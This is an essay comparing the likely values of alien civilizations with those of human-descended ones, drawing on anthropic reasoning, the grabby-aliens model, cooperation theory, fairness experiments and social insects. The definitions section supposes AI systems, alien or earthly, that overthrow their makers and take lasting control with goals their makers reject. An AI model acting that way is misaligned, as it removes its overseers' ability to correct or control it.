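# The likely values of alien civilizations compared with those of human-descended ones

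## What is being compared, and how anyone could know

The study of alien values is about what technological societies from other planets would want, if any exist, and what they would do with the matter and energy within their reach. It draws on evolutionary biology, astronomy and moral philosophy. Most people who take it up want to compare a universe shaped by aliens with one shaped by our own descendants, because if aliens would eventually use the same stars, the loss from human extinction depends partly on what they would use them for. The field is tiny, and Buhler, in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, knew of nobody working on the question directly.

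### The parties and their values

An alien civilization is a technological society, biological or artificial, that arose independently of life on Earth. A human-descended civilization is a future society whose values trace back to humans through inheritance, culture or deliberate design. It may consist largely of AI systems, as long as they have goals that humans meant to pass on. A misaligned AI is one that takes lasting control of the future and pursues goals its makers would reject on reflection.

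These definitions count an alien AI that overthrew its makers as an alien civilization, but put an AI that did the same on Earth in a separate category. The distinction is useful because people on Earth can still influence whether their own AI goes wrong, but can do nothing about alien AI. An estimate of alien values therefore has to average over aliens who kept control of their technology and aliens who lost it. Comparing that average with a human future in which everything went well would be biased in favor of humans.

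"Values" here means the goals that determine how a society uses its resources. Manners and stated creeds matter only where they affect that use. A society could greet strangers warmly and profess universal compassion, yet turn every asteroid it reached into warships. Its values would then be whatever goals led it to build the warships.

Several processes form such goals, roughly in sequence. Natural selection favours some motives over others in the animals that later build a civilization. Cultural survival then removes societies whose habits destroy them before they can leave their planet. During expansion through space, the groups that spread gain more territory, whatever they want. Moral reflection may change a society's aims once it knows more and has had longer to think. Its idealized values are what it would want at the end of that process, by its own standards of reflection. Throughout,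 a lineage is subject to value drift, which is gradual change in its values that its earlier members did not choose. Drift stops if the society reaches value lock-in, a state in which its values stay fixed for a very long time.

Discussions of the subject often conflate three questions: whether alien values resemble ours, whether aliens have experiences, and whether their future would be good. Any combination of answers is possible. A machine civilization might preserve art and knowledge much as humans would wish, yet not be conscious, meaning it would have no experiences. Creatures with goals no human would recognise might be sentient, having experiences that feel good or bad, and might enjoy a high level of welfare (how well a being's life goes for that being). Close resemblance does not guarantee a good outcome, since a near-copy of humanity would treat farmed animals as humanity does.

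Judging whether a future is good also requires a standard. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes, so for them an alien society could be right where humans are wrong. Moral anti-realists deny this and hold that values come from the minds that hold them. An anti-realist who wants the future to go well by human standards has a much more direct reason than a realist to care whether alien values resemble human ones.

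### What a single example can support

Nobody has observed an alien civilization, and Earth has produced only one technological species, so researchers rely on convergent evolution, formal models and human history. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same feature in separate lineages, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. It suggests that some solutions might recur on other planets, though all life on Earth shares one ancestry and one biochemistry. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions but can't establish whether any aliens meet them. Human history records how values have changed in a technological species, but it is short, and its societies have copied and conquered one another, so they are far from independent.

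Buhler thinks this is enough to work with, and sees no reason why predicting aliens' values should be harder than modelling how they spread. That seems too hopeful, because a model of alien expansion has at least one observation to fit, the lack of any visible sign of aliens in the sky, and we have no comparable observation for values. One reader replied to Buhler's essay that current ideas about alien life are largely "non-empirical guesswork".

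The usual way to generalize from one case is the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that humans are typical of their kind unless there is evidence to the contrary. In its original form, according to Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, we should regard our civilization as randomly picked from all civilizations. Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, defends it as a betting strategy. In his example, each guest at a meeting is given a white or black hat and can see everyone's hat but their own. 80 percent of the hats are white. If every guest assumes they are typical and bets on white, 80 percent of them win, whereas only half would win by tossing a coin.

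The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the guest can see the other hats. Someone wondering about alien values is like a guest who knows the colour of only one hat and wants to infer the rest.

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to treating humans as a random pick from all intelligent beings. Suppose there are H humans and an unknown number J of intelligent beings on Jupiter. If a human counts as a random draw from the whole population, the chance of being human is H/(H+J), so being human is evidence against any theory on which Jupiter is crowded. Hartle and Srednicki reply that no draw took place, and they call reasoning as if one had the "selection fallacy". Intelligent beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted one another, and they would have done so however many Jovians there were.

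A reply in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) starts with a claim anyone can check, that people do well to treat themselves as typical humans. It then imagines the other observers living in colonies on distant worlds, and finally supposes that these colonists evolved there independently instead of travelling from Earth. The reply suggests that the inference shouldn't change, because the final arrangement is the same. That may hold for questions about where observers live. But independent evolution matters a good deal for questions about values, because it removes shared ancestry, the main reason to expect colonists to want what we want.

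*Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* argues that the principle that we are typical has little content until someone names the group, because everyone is typical of some groups and atypical of others. Humans might be typical of tool-using species but very unusual among species that build spacecraft.

Even if humans are a random draw from all technological species, one draw is weak evidence about the others. Let *f* be the share of technological species whose members readily help strangers, and suppose that before considering humans, every value of *f* between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). Humans have the trait, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by *f*, the chance of drawing such a species, and the normalized probability density is 2*f*. The probability that more than half of technological species have the trait rises from 1/2 to 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4, and the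 expected share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the 95 percent lower bound on *f* is only the square root of 0.05, about 0.22, so helpful species could still be a small minority.

A different prior gives a very different answer. Someone who starts out thinking the trait is rare might have a prior density of 9(1−*f*)⁸, which gives an expected share of one in ten. Learning that humans have the trait would raise their probability that most species have it from 0.2 percent to about 1 percent. The human case makes both people think the trait is more common than they did before, but they still disagree widely.

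Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, apply the uniform version of this calculation to countries. A woman born in Wales who has spent her life in a cell, and knows nothing about populations, should give a probability of 3/4 to Wales having more people than the United States. By the same reasoning, someone born in Monaco reaches the same figure for Monaco, which accounts for only about four in a million of the world's births. Brewer and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in the method, since any statistical procedure misleads the few people who receive unrepresentative data. Humans have no way of checking whether their own species is similarly unrepresentative of technological species.

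The calculation also assumes that humans could have existed without the trait. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) uses an urn of red and white balls to show what happens when this kind of assumption fails. If someone draws one ball and it is white, white balls are probably common. But if you sleep while someone draws ball after ball, and they wake you only when a white one comes up, you will see a white ball whether white is common or rare. You can conclude only that the urn held at least one. The paper applies this to the origin of life, since observers can only arise on a planet that has life. It uses a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. If the galaxy has ten habitable worlds, the existence of life on Earth then puts a 95 percent lower bound of about 1.5 percent on the chance of life arising on any one of them. With ten million habitable worlds, the bound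 drops to one in ten million.

The same problem may apply to values. A species indifferent to strangers might never wonder what aliens care about. If only helpful species ask the question, every species that asks will find itself helpful, whatever the true share of helpful species, so the human case gives no reason to update the prior.

A second example would avoid this problem. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) points out that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but we did not have to find an independent origin of life anywhere else. Discovering one would therefore be much stronger evidence that life is common. Evidence of this kind about values would require a second civilization, which would be even rarer.

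### Typical civilizations and typical resources

An average that counts each civilization equally can also be the wrong one. Brewer and colleagues note that an observer who reasons from their own existence is in effect drawn from all individuals, and so is more likely to come from a civilization with a large population. The future of the universe depends on a third weighting, by the resources each civilization controls, under which a few civilizations could outweigh all the others.

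The comparison concerns expansionist civilizations, which keep spreading through space and use what they reach. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known model of these civilizations and calls them "grabby". In the model, they appear at random places, expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and keep going until they meet one another. No new grabby civilization can arise inside territory that another already holds.

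Hanson and colleagues estimate three parameters: the number of "hard steps" on the way from dead matter to an expansionist civilization, the rate at which such civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand. Each hard step is so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*, and Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a middle value for the power that applies across large volumes of space. They set the overall rate of appearance by treating humanity's present date as a fair sample of the dates at which expansionist civilizations begin. Slow expanders would be visible as altered regions that look larger than the full moon, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so most observers they haven't yet reached see nothing. Since we see no such regions, Hanson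 and colleagues infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

By these estimates, expansionist civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, depending on the inputs. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waits runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from about 190 million to 880 million years.

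Suppose that ten thousand civilizations stay home for every one that expands, and that each one that stays home uses a single star. An expansionist civilization at the low end of the model's range holds 100,000 galaxies. At the paper's average of about 100 million stars per galaxy, that is ten trillion stars. If the expansionist civilization uses them all, the ten thousand others together account for a billionth of the stars in use. Almost every star in use therefore belongs to the expansionist civilization, even though the typical civilization never leaves home. Hanson and colleagues similarly write that a few exceptions "could have a vastly disproportionate impact on the universe".

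Hanson and colleagues argue that the date humanity appeared is usable evidence about expanding civilizations even if humans never expand. That may work for dates, but it works less well for values, which further weakens the human example. If only one civilization in ten thousand expands, the ones that do may well want different things from the rest, and expansion may itself select for certain goals.

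The figures in the model also rest on different kinds of support. The meeting times are derived from the parameters. The expectation that anyone expands at all is an inference from Earth, where species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into new territory when they could. The rate of appearance relies on the principle of mediocrity, and critics dispute the further step from humanity's early arrival to the existence of expansionist aliens. The model's creators call it "plausibly over-simplified". The estimate of speed depends on expansion being visible, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread with very little outward sign. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is out there. These uncertainties also affect any estimate of the recovered share, the fraction of the resources humans would have used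 that other civilizations would use instead.

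## Why natural selection might give aliens cooperation, empathy and fairness

One technological species is a poor sample from which to generalize about alien values. Evolutionary theory offers another basis for predictions, because anything that follows from natural selection alone should hold on every planet where selection operates. Several writers use this reasoning to argue that aliens with advanced technology would have social motives rather like ours. They are probably right that selection operates wherever there is complex life, and that building a spacecraft requires cooperation. It is much harder to show that these premises lead to empathy or a sense of fairness.

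### From selection to society

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, pass their differences on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. None of this depends on DNA or Earth's chemistry. Some very simple alien life might not undergo selection, since a molecule that copied itself perfectly would never vary, and one that copied itself very badly would soon fall apart. But biologists know of no other process that produces things like eyes and limbs without a designer, so any alien that has them either evolved or was made by beings that did.

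Complex bodies depend on a kind of cooperation. Genes joined into genomes, and single cells into animals and plants, and each time the parts stopped reproducing on their own. On Earth this has happened only where something removed almost all conflict between the parts. An animal grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells are genetic copies of each other, and a liver cell's genes are passed on just as well through the sperm or eggs. Complex aliens probably have some equivalent, but it would tell us little about how they treat one another, since tigers live alone even though the cells in a tiger's body cooperate almost perfectly.

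In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum extends the argument from animals' bodies to their social behavior. He treats cooperation as an answer to problems that arise on any planet, such as predation. According to NHBS's review of the book, he thinks predation soon appears in any ecosystem, and animals that cooperate are better protected. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Arik Kershenbaum on What Aliens Will Be Like*, he says human intelligence probably grew out of social life, since our ancestors had to remember who had worked with them and who had annoyed them, though he admits this is contentious. He also thinks technology requires language, because anyone building a spaceship has to be able to ask others for tools.

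The anthropologist Jerome Barkow states the last step more strongly, arguing in Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014) that a solitary species without culture, however clever, is very unlikely to accumulate the knowledge needed for interstellar communication. This is the best part of the case because it relies on the nature of technology, not on primate history. Metallurgy and electronics take many lifetimes to develop, and a solitary genius's discoveries would die with it. Octopuses fit the pattern, since they are good at puzzles but live mostly alone and have no technology.

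So alien engineers, or whoever built them, very likely learned from one another and worked together. How widely they cooperated, and why, remains open.

### Five ways for cooperation to evolve

Biologists have a precise account of when cooperation can evolve. A cooperator gives up an amount *c* of fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) so that another individual gains a larger amount *b*. A defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit. When two cooperators meet, each gains *b* − *c*. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains *b* and the cooperator loses *c*. Defecting leaves an individual better off by *c* whatever the other does, so defectors take over in a population that mixes at random. Everyone then gains nothing, whereas each would gain *b* − *c* if all cooperated.

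Cooperation therefore needs a mechanism that directs its benefits towards other cooperators. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, describes five in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), each with a threshold. The last column of the table gives the threshold when the recipient gains three times what the helper loses.

| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
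|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | *r*: relatedness, the probability of sharing a gene by descent | *r* above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | *w*: probability that the same two individuals meet again | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | *q*: probability of knowing the other's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k*: average number of neighbours each individual has | fewer than 3 neighbours |
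| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: maximum group size; *m*: number of groups | *n* less than twice *m* |

Kin selection works because relatives carry copies of the same genes. The relatedness of two brothers is 1/2 and that of two cousins is 1/8. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a relative can have three more. If the relative is a sibling, the genes behind the act gain 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, and lose 1, so the habit spreads. If the relative is a cousin, they gain only 3/8 and the habit dies out. Biologists call the condition that the gain must exceed the loss Hamilton's rule. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, but at those numbers the genes only break even, so he would have to save at least three brothers or nine cousins to satisfy the rule.

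Aliens might have families quite different from ours. Kershenbaum notes that kinship doesn't require sex, since even a bacterium is more closely related to its immediate descendants than to its distant ones, and that multiple parentage could take more than one form. Relatedness would depend on the form. In a species with three unrelated parents per child, where each parent carries three copies of every gene and passes on one, full siblings would have a relatedness of 1/3. The act that selection favored between human siblings would then bring no net genetic gain or loss. Some help for relatives should still evolve. Cataneo (2021), in *Book Review*, reports that Kershenbaum expects kin selection to produce at least some cooperation on any planet where relatedness exists.

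Unrelated animals can also gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. Nowak compares a player who always defects with one who plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at the first meeting and then copying the partner's previous move. Each time a player helps, the partner gains *b* and the helper loses *c*. If the probability of another meeting is *w*, the expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*). When *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 per meeting, while a defector facing tit-for-tat gains 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. If *w* is 1/2, the expected number of meetings is two, so tit-for-tat players gain 4 each and do better than the defector. If *w* drops to 1/4, the expected number falls to 4/3, so they gain only about 2.7 each and cooperation collapses. In general, cooperation holds up if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*,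 or equivalently if *w* > *c*/*b*.

Cooperation is easier to maintain than to start. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 at the first meeting with each of them and never gets anything back. Mistakes also cause trouble, because one accidental defection sets two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, here 2/3, and copes better with mistakes. Selection can thus favour something that looks like forgiveness, but it can also favour opportunism. Win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats any move that has just succeeded, maintains cooperation better than tit-for-tat does. But a player using it who accidentally defects against someone who always cooperates will gain from the defection and keep defecting.

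Indirect reciprocity may matter most for a technological species. Individuals help those with a good reputation, even if the two will never meet again, and get help from others in return. Keeping track of reputations takes memory and gossip, and Nowak supposes that these demands played a decisive part in the evolution of human intelligence. He also connects indirect reciprocity with the origin of morality. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of norms for awarding reputations. Under the norm that emerged, individuals gain a good reputation by helping good individuals or refusing to help bad ones, and a bad reputation by helping bad ones. A species that evolved this way would have something recognisable as morality, and would consider it wrong to help an outcast.

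However, reputation is a fragile basis for cooperation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested eight norms that earlier theory had identified as promising. Nearly all had trouble evolving when there was noise in the system. Occasional generosity raised one norm's share of the population from 24.3 to 27.4 percent, but unconditional defection was still the most likely outcome.

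The two remaining mechanisms depend on who lives near whom. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) derived the network condition in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Under this condition, cooperators survive by forming clusters and helping their neighbours. Traulsen and Nowak (2006) derived the group condition in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, assuming that selection is weak and groups rarely split. Defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Each time a group splits, another dies out, which limits the total population.

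Nowak's list of five mechanisms is incomplete. He mentions punishment and voluntary participation himself, and *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* (2026), which still starts from his five, adds several that later researchers have studied.

Because the thresholds are mathematical results, they apply to aliens as much as to ants. Kershenbaum makes the same point when he calls game theory "a simple technique, applicable on any planet". But each rule only gives a condition under which cooperation can evolve, and nobody knows the values of *r*, *w* or *q* beyond Earth. Alien technology would show only that its builders met at least one of the conditions or came to cooperate in some other way. Their values could depend heavily on which condition they met. A species that relied mainly on kinship might build a civilization of rival dynasties,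 whereas members of one that relied on reputation might care intensely about what strangers think of them. Those are guesses, and the rules give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

### Fair shares

A taste for fair division is a more specific trait than a willingness to cooperate. Economists usually study it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. In experiments in industrial societies, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often refuse offers below 20 percent.

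In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) tested whether selection could produce this behaviour. Each simulated player had a fixed offer to make as proposer and a minimum to accept as responder, and players who earned more left more offspring. Offers and demands both evolved towards very low values when proposers knew nothing about responders, but fair offers spread when proposers could sometimes find out which deals a responder had accepted before.

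For example, suppose proposers offer a responder 20 of their 100 coins, or 40 if they know the responder refuses low offers. A responder who accepts anything always gets 20. One who refuses low offers gets 40 from proposers who know this and nothing from the others, and so earns more on average if more than half of proposers know. If the responder feels indignation at low offers, it leads them to give up coins now for a reputation that brings better offers later.

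In a model by Rand and colleagues (2013), described in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, fair offers evolved even though players had no reputations. Players tended to copy successful strategies but made mistakes about who was succeeding, and new strategies kept appearing at random. Over a range of settings, average offers were between 30 and 50 percent of the total, and average demands were between 25 and 40 percent. Refusing 20 coins out of 100 costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80, so the responder gains relative to the proposer. When selection is weak, this relative gain can outweigh the absolute loss. Generous offers succeed because demands vary across the population, so a proposer who offers little will often meet someone who refuses.

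Both models make it plausible that aliens would resist very unequal deals. But in the second, refusal spreads partly because it hurts the other player more than the one who refuses, which is closer to spite than to a concern for fairness.

Field experiments suggest that natural selection has not given even humans a single idea of a fair share. Henrich and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, had people play the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who almost never refused an offer, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders turned down offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where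 making a living required cooperation beyond the family. This much variation within one species, over a few thousand years of cultural history, is a reason not to expect aliens to agree with any particular human society about who should get what.

### Fairness and helping in other animals

If social life tends to produce a sense of fairness, other social animals should show signs of it. The best-known evidence is *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003), in which Brosnan and de Waal trained five female capuchin monkeys to hand an experimenter a small stone in exchange for food. When two monkeys side by side both got cucumber, they almost always completed the exchange. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins prefer, the monkey still getting cucumber kept the stone or rejected the food in about half of trials. When the neighbour got the grape without handing over anything, failures to exchange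 rose to around 80 percent.

The monkeys may have objected to getting a worse reward than a neighbour, or they may have seen a grape, expected one, and been frustrated to get cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal included a control in which the grape went into an empty cage, but critics still argue about whether it rules out the second explanation. Engelmann and colleagues (2017) found that chimpanzees refused poor food more often when a human handed it over than when a machine did, and suggested a third explanation, that the chimpanzees were disappointed in the human.

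Ritov and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* by pooling the original data from more than twenty studies in which animals could accept or refuse unequal rewards. The data included about 60,000 observations of 18 species. Overall, animals did not refuse food more often because a partner was getting something better. The analysis covers only tasks of this type, so some species may have a sense of fairness that these tasks do not reveal. Still, it removes most of the support that the capuchin result had seemed to give.

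The case for fair-minded aliens is weaker if aversion to unequal treatment evolved only once, in the human line, because the argument from convergent evolution depends on a trait having appeared many times. Humans are also the only animals with advanced technology and large-scale cooperation between non-relatives, so fairness may tend to evolve alongside them, but the evidence for that is a single case.

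The evidence for helping is stronger. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube from outside, but nobody had taught it how. Over twelve daily one-hour sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube and did so regularly, compared with 5 of 40 when it was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rats usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat.

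The rats may have felt something of the cagemate's distress and wanted to end it, wanted to end their own discomfort at the alarm calls, or wanted company. Silberberg and colleagues argued for company in 2014, after their own rats proved keener to open the door when it gave them contact with the trapped rat. In the original experiment, rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat came out into a separate arena, but by then they had already learned the habit. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues later found that rats given an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates, though they still opened tubes of chocolate. This suggests that company isn't the whole explanation and that the free rat has to be upset before it will help, but it leaves open whether the rat cares about its cagemate or only about feeling better.

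In a more recent study, *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, Sun and colleagues (2025) placed mice with anaesthetized cagemates. The mice sniffed and groomed them, then bit at their mouths and pulled on their tongues, and the unconscious animals woke sooner. The mice did this more for familiar companions than for strangers. An unconscious mouse makes no alarm calls, so a wish to stop an unpleasant noise can't explain the behaviour, though curiosity or an instinctive reaction to a motionless companion might.

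Rats and mice are close relatives, so their helpfulness may have evolved only once. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that some social animals on other planets help their companions. Whether they would do so out of anything like sympathy is a separate question.

### Behaviour and motive

Selection acts on what animals do, and only indirectly on their motives. Biologists call an act altruistic if it benefits others but harms the one performing it, whatever that individual feels. Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *The philosophy of social evolution* gives the example of a social amoeba that lives as a single cell until food runs short. The amoebae then signal to their neighbours and gather, and some die forming a stalk that lifts the rest up to spread as spores. Amoebae have no brains, and nobody thinks the ones in the stalk feel compassion.

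Even in animals with brains, simple habits can produce cooperation. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (2023) looks at mothers that nurse one another's calves. They may be following a rule as simple as "help anyone if helped by someone". The paper lists reciprocity, kinship, enforcement and deception among the routes to cooperation. In the model in *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks*, groups of neighbours change their strategies together whenever all of them gain, and these self-interested decisions lead them to behave altruistically.

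Engineers in three alien species might all keep one another's air supply running, but for different reasons. In the first species, an engineer is distressed when a colleague can't breathe. In the second, each engineer calculates that a colleague who survives will return the favour. In the third, everyone fears the penalty for negligence. Nowak's inequalities give the same result for all three species because the behaviour, costs and benefits are the same.

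The differences appear when the person who needs help is unrelated to the helper, will never meet the helper again, and can't affect anyone's reputation. Then *r*, *w* and *q* are all zero, and the first three conditions fail however large the benefit. Calculating engineers would stop helping, and so would frightened ones if nobody was watching. Engineers who felt distress might help anyway, because strangers can also trigger a feeling that evolved for dealing with partners. Humans give money to strangers overseas, which doesn't help the givers' genes spread. Predicting whether aliens would do the same requires knowing their motives, which the models don't include.

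Selection may favour genuine feeling over calculation. The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people look for partners who will be honest even when they could gain by cheating, and that emotions such as guilt, which are hard to fake, help to identify them. Calculating individuals would then lose out because others could recognise them. This argument should also apply to aliens who choose their partners and can read one another reasonably well. It is weaker where they can easily fake feelings, or where strong institutions punish cheats and nobody needs to trust anyone's character. It also supports only loyalty to partners, so an alien could be incapable of betraying a friend but indifferent to everyone else.

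The mechanisms that produce cooperation tend to separate partners from outsiders. In the group-selection model, generosity inside a group spreads because other groups disappear. Kershenbaum writes that "violence may be necessary for large-scale cooperation and innovation". In a 2014 experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not their own. The rats had learned whom to treat as companions, so the boundary can change. But an animal has to live alongside others before it includes them, and aliens won't have grown up with us. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020) raises the same difficulty for the search for alien radio signals, since beaming messages across the galaxy would use a lot of resources to help strangers, and kin selection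 gives no reason to do it.

Robin Hanson, first author on the grabby aliens paper, has a more basic objection to inferring alien values from their evolutionary past. In *A Zoologist’s Guide to Our Past*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that natural selection probably works in similar ways on all inhabited planets, and he can "even somewhat buy" that sociality and language come before advanced technology. He objects to Kershenbaum's further prediction that the aliens we meet will have families and pets, read books and care for their children. Hanson argues that by the time we meet them, aliens will have spent many millions of years redesigning themselves, a process much faster than natural selection, and he sees no reason why traits from their early history should survive it.

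Kershenbaum argues in his book that even superintelligent machines would have to compete with one another and so would remain subject to game theory. He replied to Hanson's review that their views were not far apart, and that as a zoologist he had kept his expectations about life after biology to a single chapter. Competition between designed beings may well preserve cooperation, but not necessarily the feelings that first produced it. If beings could edit their own minds, natural selection would no longer determine which of their evolved feelings they kept. They could replace empathy with a reliable contract if the contract worked better, or they could keep their empathy, or extend it, because they valued it.

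## Minds from hive, clonal and solitary lineages

Aliens who could redesign their own minds would start from the feelings evolution had given them, which would depend on how their ancestors bred and lived. Humans descend from primates that reproduce sexually, raise a few young that need a lot of care, and live among many non-relatives. Much of human morality fits that way of life. Marriage, a parent's duty to each child and the right to start a family would mean little to an ant. Biologists can work out fairly well what selection favours in animals that live differently. They can only guess what such animals would value if they became intelligent, though some guesses are better supported than others.

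### Darwin's bees and Wilson's termites

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. He reasoned that hunger and anger fade once satisfied, but the social instinct is always present. An animal that could remember its past would therefore regret the times it had followed a passing impulse instead. Once it had language, public opinion would guide how it acted for the common good.

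An alien species could have a conscience and still differ from us about which acts are right. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Both examples come from real hives, where workers kill the males and queens kill young queens.

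The Irish philosopher Frances Power Cobbe objected to Darwin's bee example almost at once, in an 1871 essay that Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe*. Cobbe accepted that duties vary with circumstances, since nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food. She compared morality to geometry, where a triangle always has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but only measurement can show whether a particular field is such a triangle. Likewise, she thought, the principle of benevolence is fixed and experience shows what it requires. But she could not imagine circumstances in which benevolence would require killing the drones. The bees would therefore need different principles, and she thought no true conscience could have those. She also feared that the example left no objective right and wrong.

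Darwin first answered Cobbe through a letter from his wife, *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe* (1871). He thought the bees would still follow the principle of acting for the good of the community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that a "superior bee" would look for a milder solution to overpopulation. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

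Darwin and Cobbe were defending different principles. Darwin's bees still have a duty to the community, but no benevolence towards each individual in it, since they kill drones to benefit the rest of the hive. Human morality includes both principles, and people notice the difference mainly when the two conflict. In another lineage, one might be much weaker than the other, or missing.

In *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), the Harvard entomologist E. O. Wilson speaks as a scholar from an imaginary civilization of ten-kilogram termites that write in scent. The termites love darkness, hold the caste system sacred and regard personal rights as evil. They forbid workers to reproduce, and their sick give up their bodies as food, because "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat". They consider these values largely self-evident and binding on everyone, as many human philosophers have considered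 their own ethics.

Wilson wanted to show that human morality occupies a tiny part of the range of possible moralities. As predictions, his fantasy and Darwin's both rely on the weak assumption that an insect's intelligent descendants would approve of what the insect does now. Males of many primate species kill infants fathered by rivals, yet humans, who are also primates, generally regard this as monstrous. A better method is to ask why selection favours a habit and whether that reason would still apply to an intelligent species.

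### Hive species

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial. Edward O. Wilson defines a eusocial species as one that lives in groups of several generations, divides its labour, and has members who give up some of their own interests for the group (*Edward O. Wilson's New Take on Human Nature*, Smithsonian Magazine). He counts humans as eusocial. The stricter definition used here also requires a few breeders and many workers that are sterile or nearly so.

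Sterile workers look like a puzzle for natural selection, and biologists once thought that a calculation of relatedness had solved it. In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilized eggs and males from unfertilized ones, a system called haplodiploidy. A male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother. Since each parent supplies half of a female's genes, the relatedness between sisters is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. A female shares only genes from her mother with a brother, because he has no father, so her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

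| Relative of a female | Humans and termites | Ants, bees and wasps | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sister | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Full brother | 1/2 | 1/4 | no males |
| Daughter | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half-sister with the same mother | 1/4 | 1/4 | none |
| Full sister's child | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1 |

A female ant is more closely related to her full sisters than she would be to her own daughters, but this alone doesn't explain why she stays at home and helps her mother breed. Workers also rear brothers, and if they rear equal numbers of each, their average relatedness to the young they rear is 1/2, the same as it would be to their own offspring. A colony can raise the average by rearing mostly sisters. But if every colony does so, males become scarce and each one leaves more offspring than a female does, which cancels the advantage.

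Termites are a clearer counterexample. Both sexes have two sets of genes, so termite siblings are no more closely related than human siblings, yet termites have sterile workers and soldiers of both sexes. There are also thousands of wasp species in which full sisters share 3/4 of their genes by descent but live alone.

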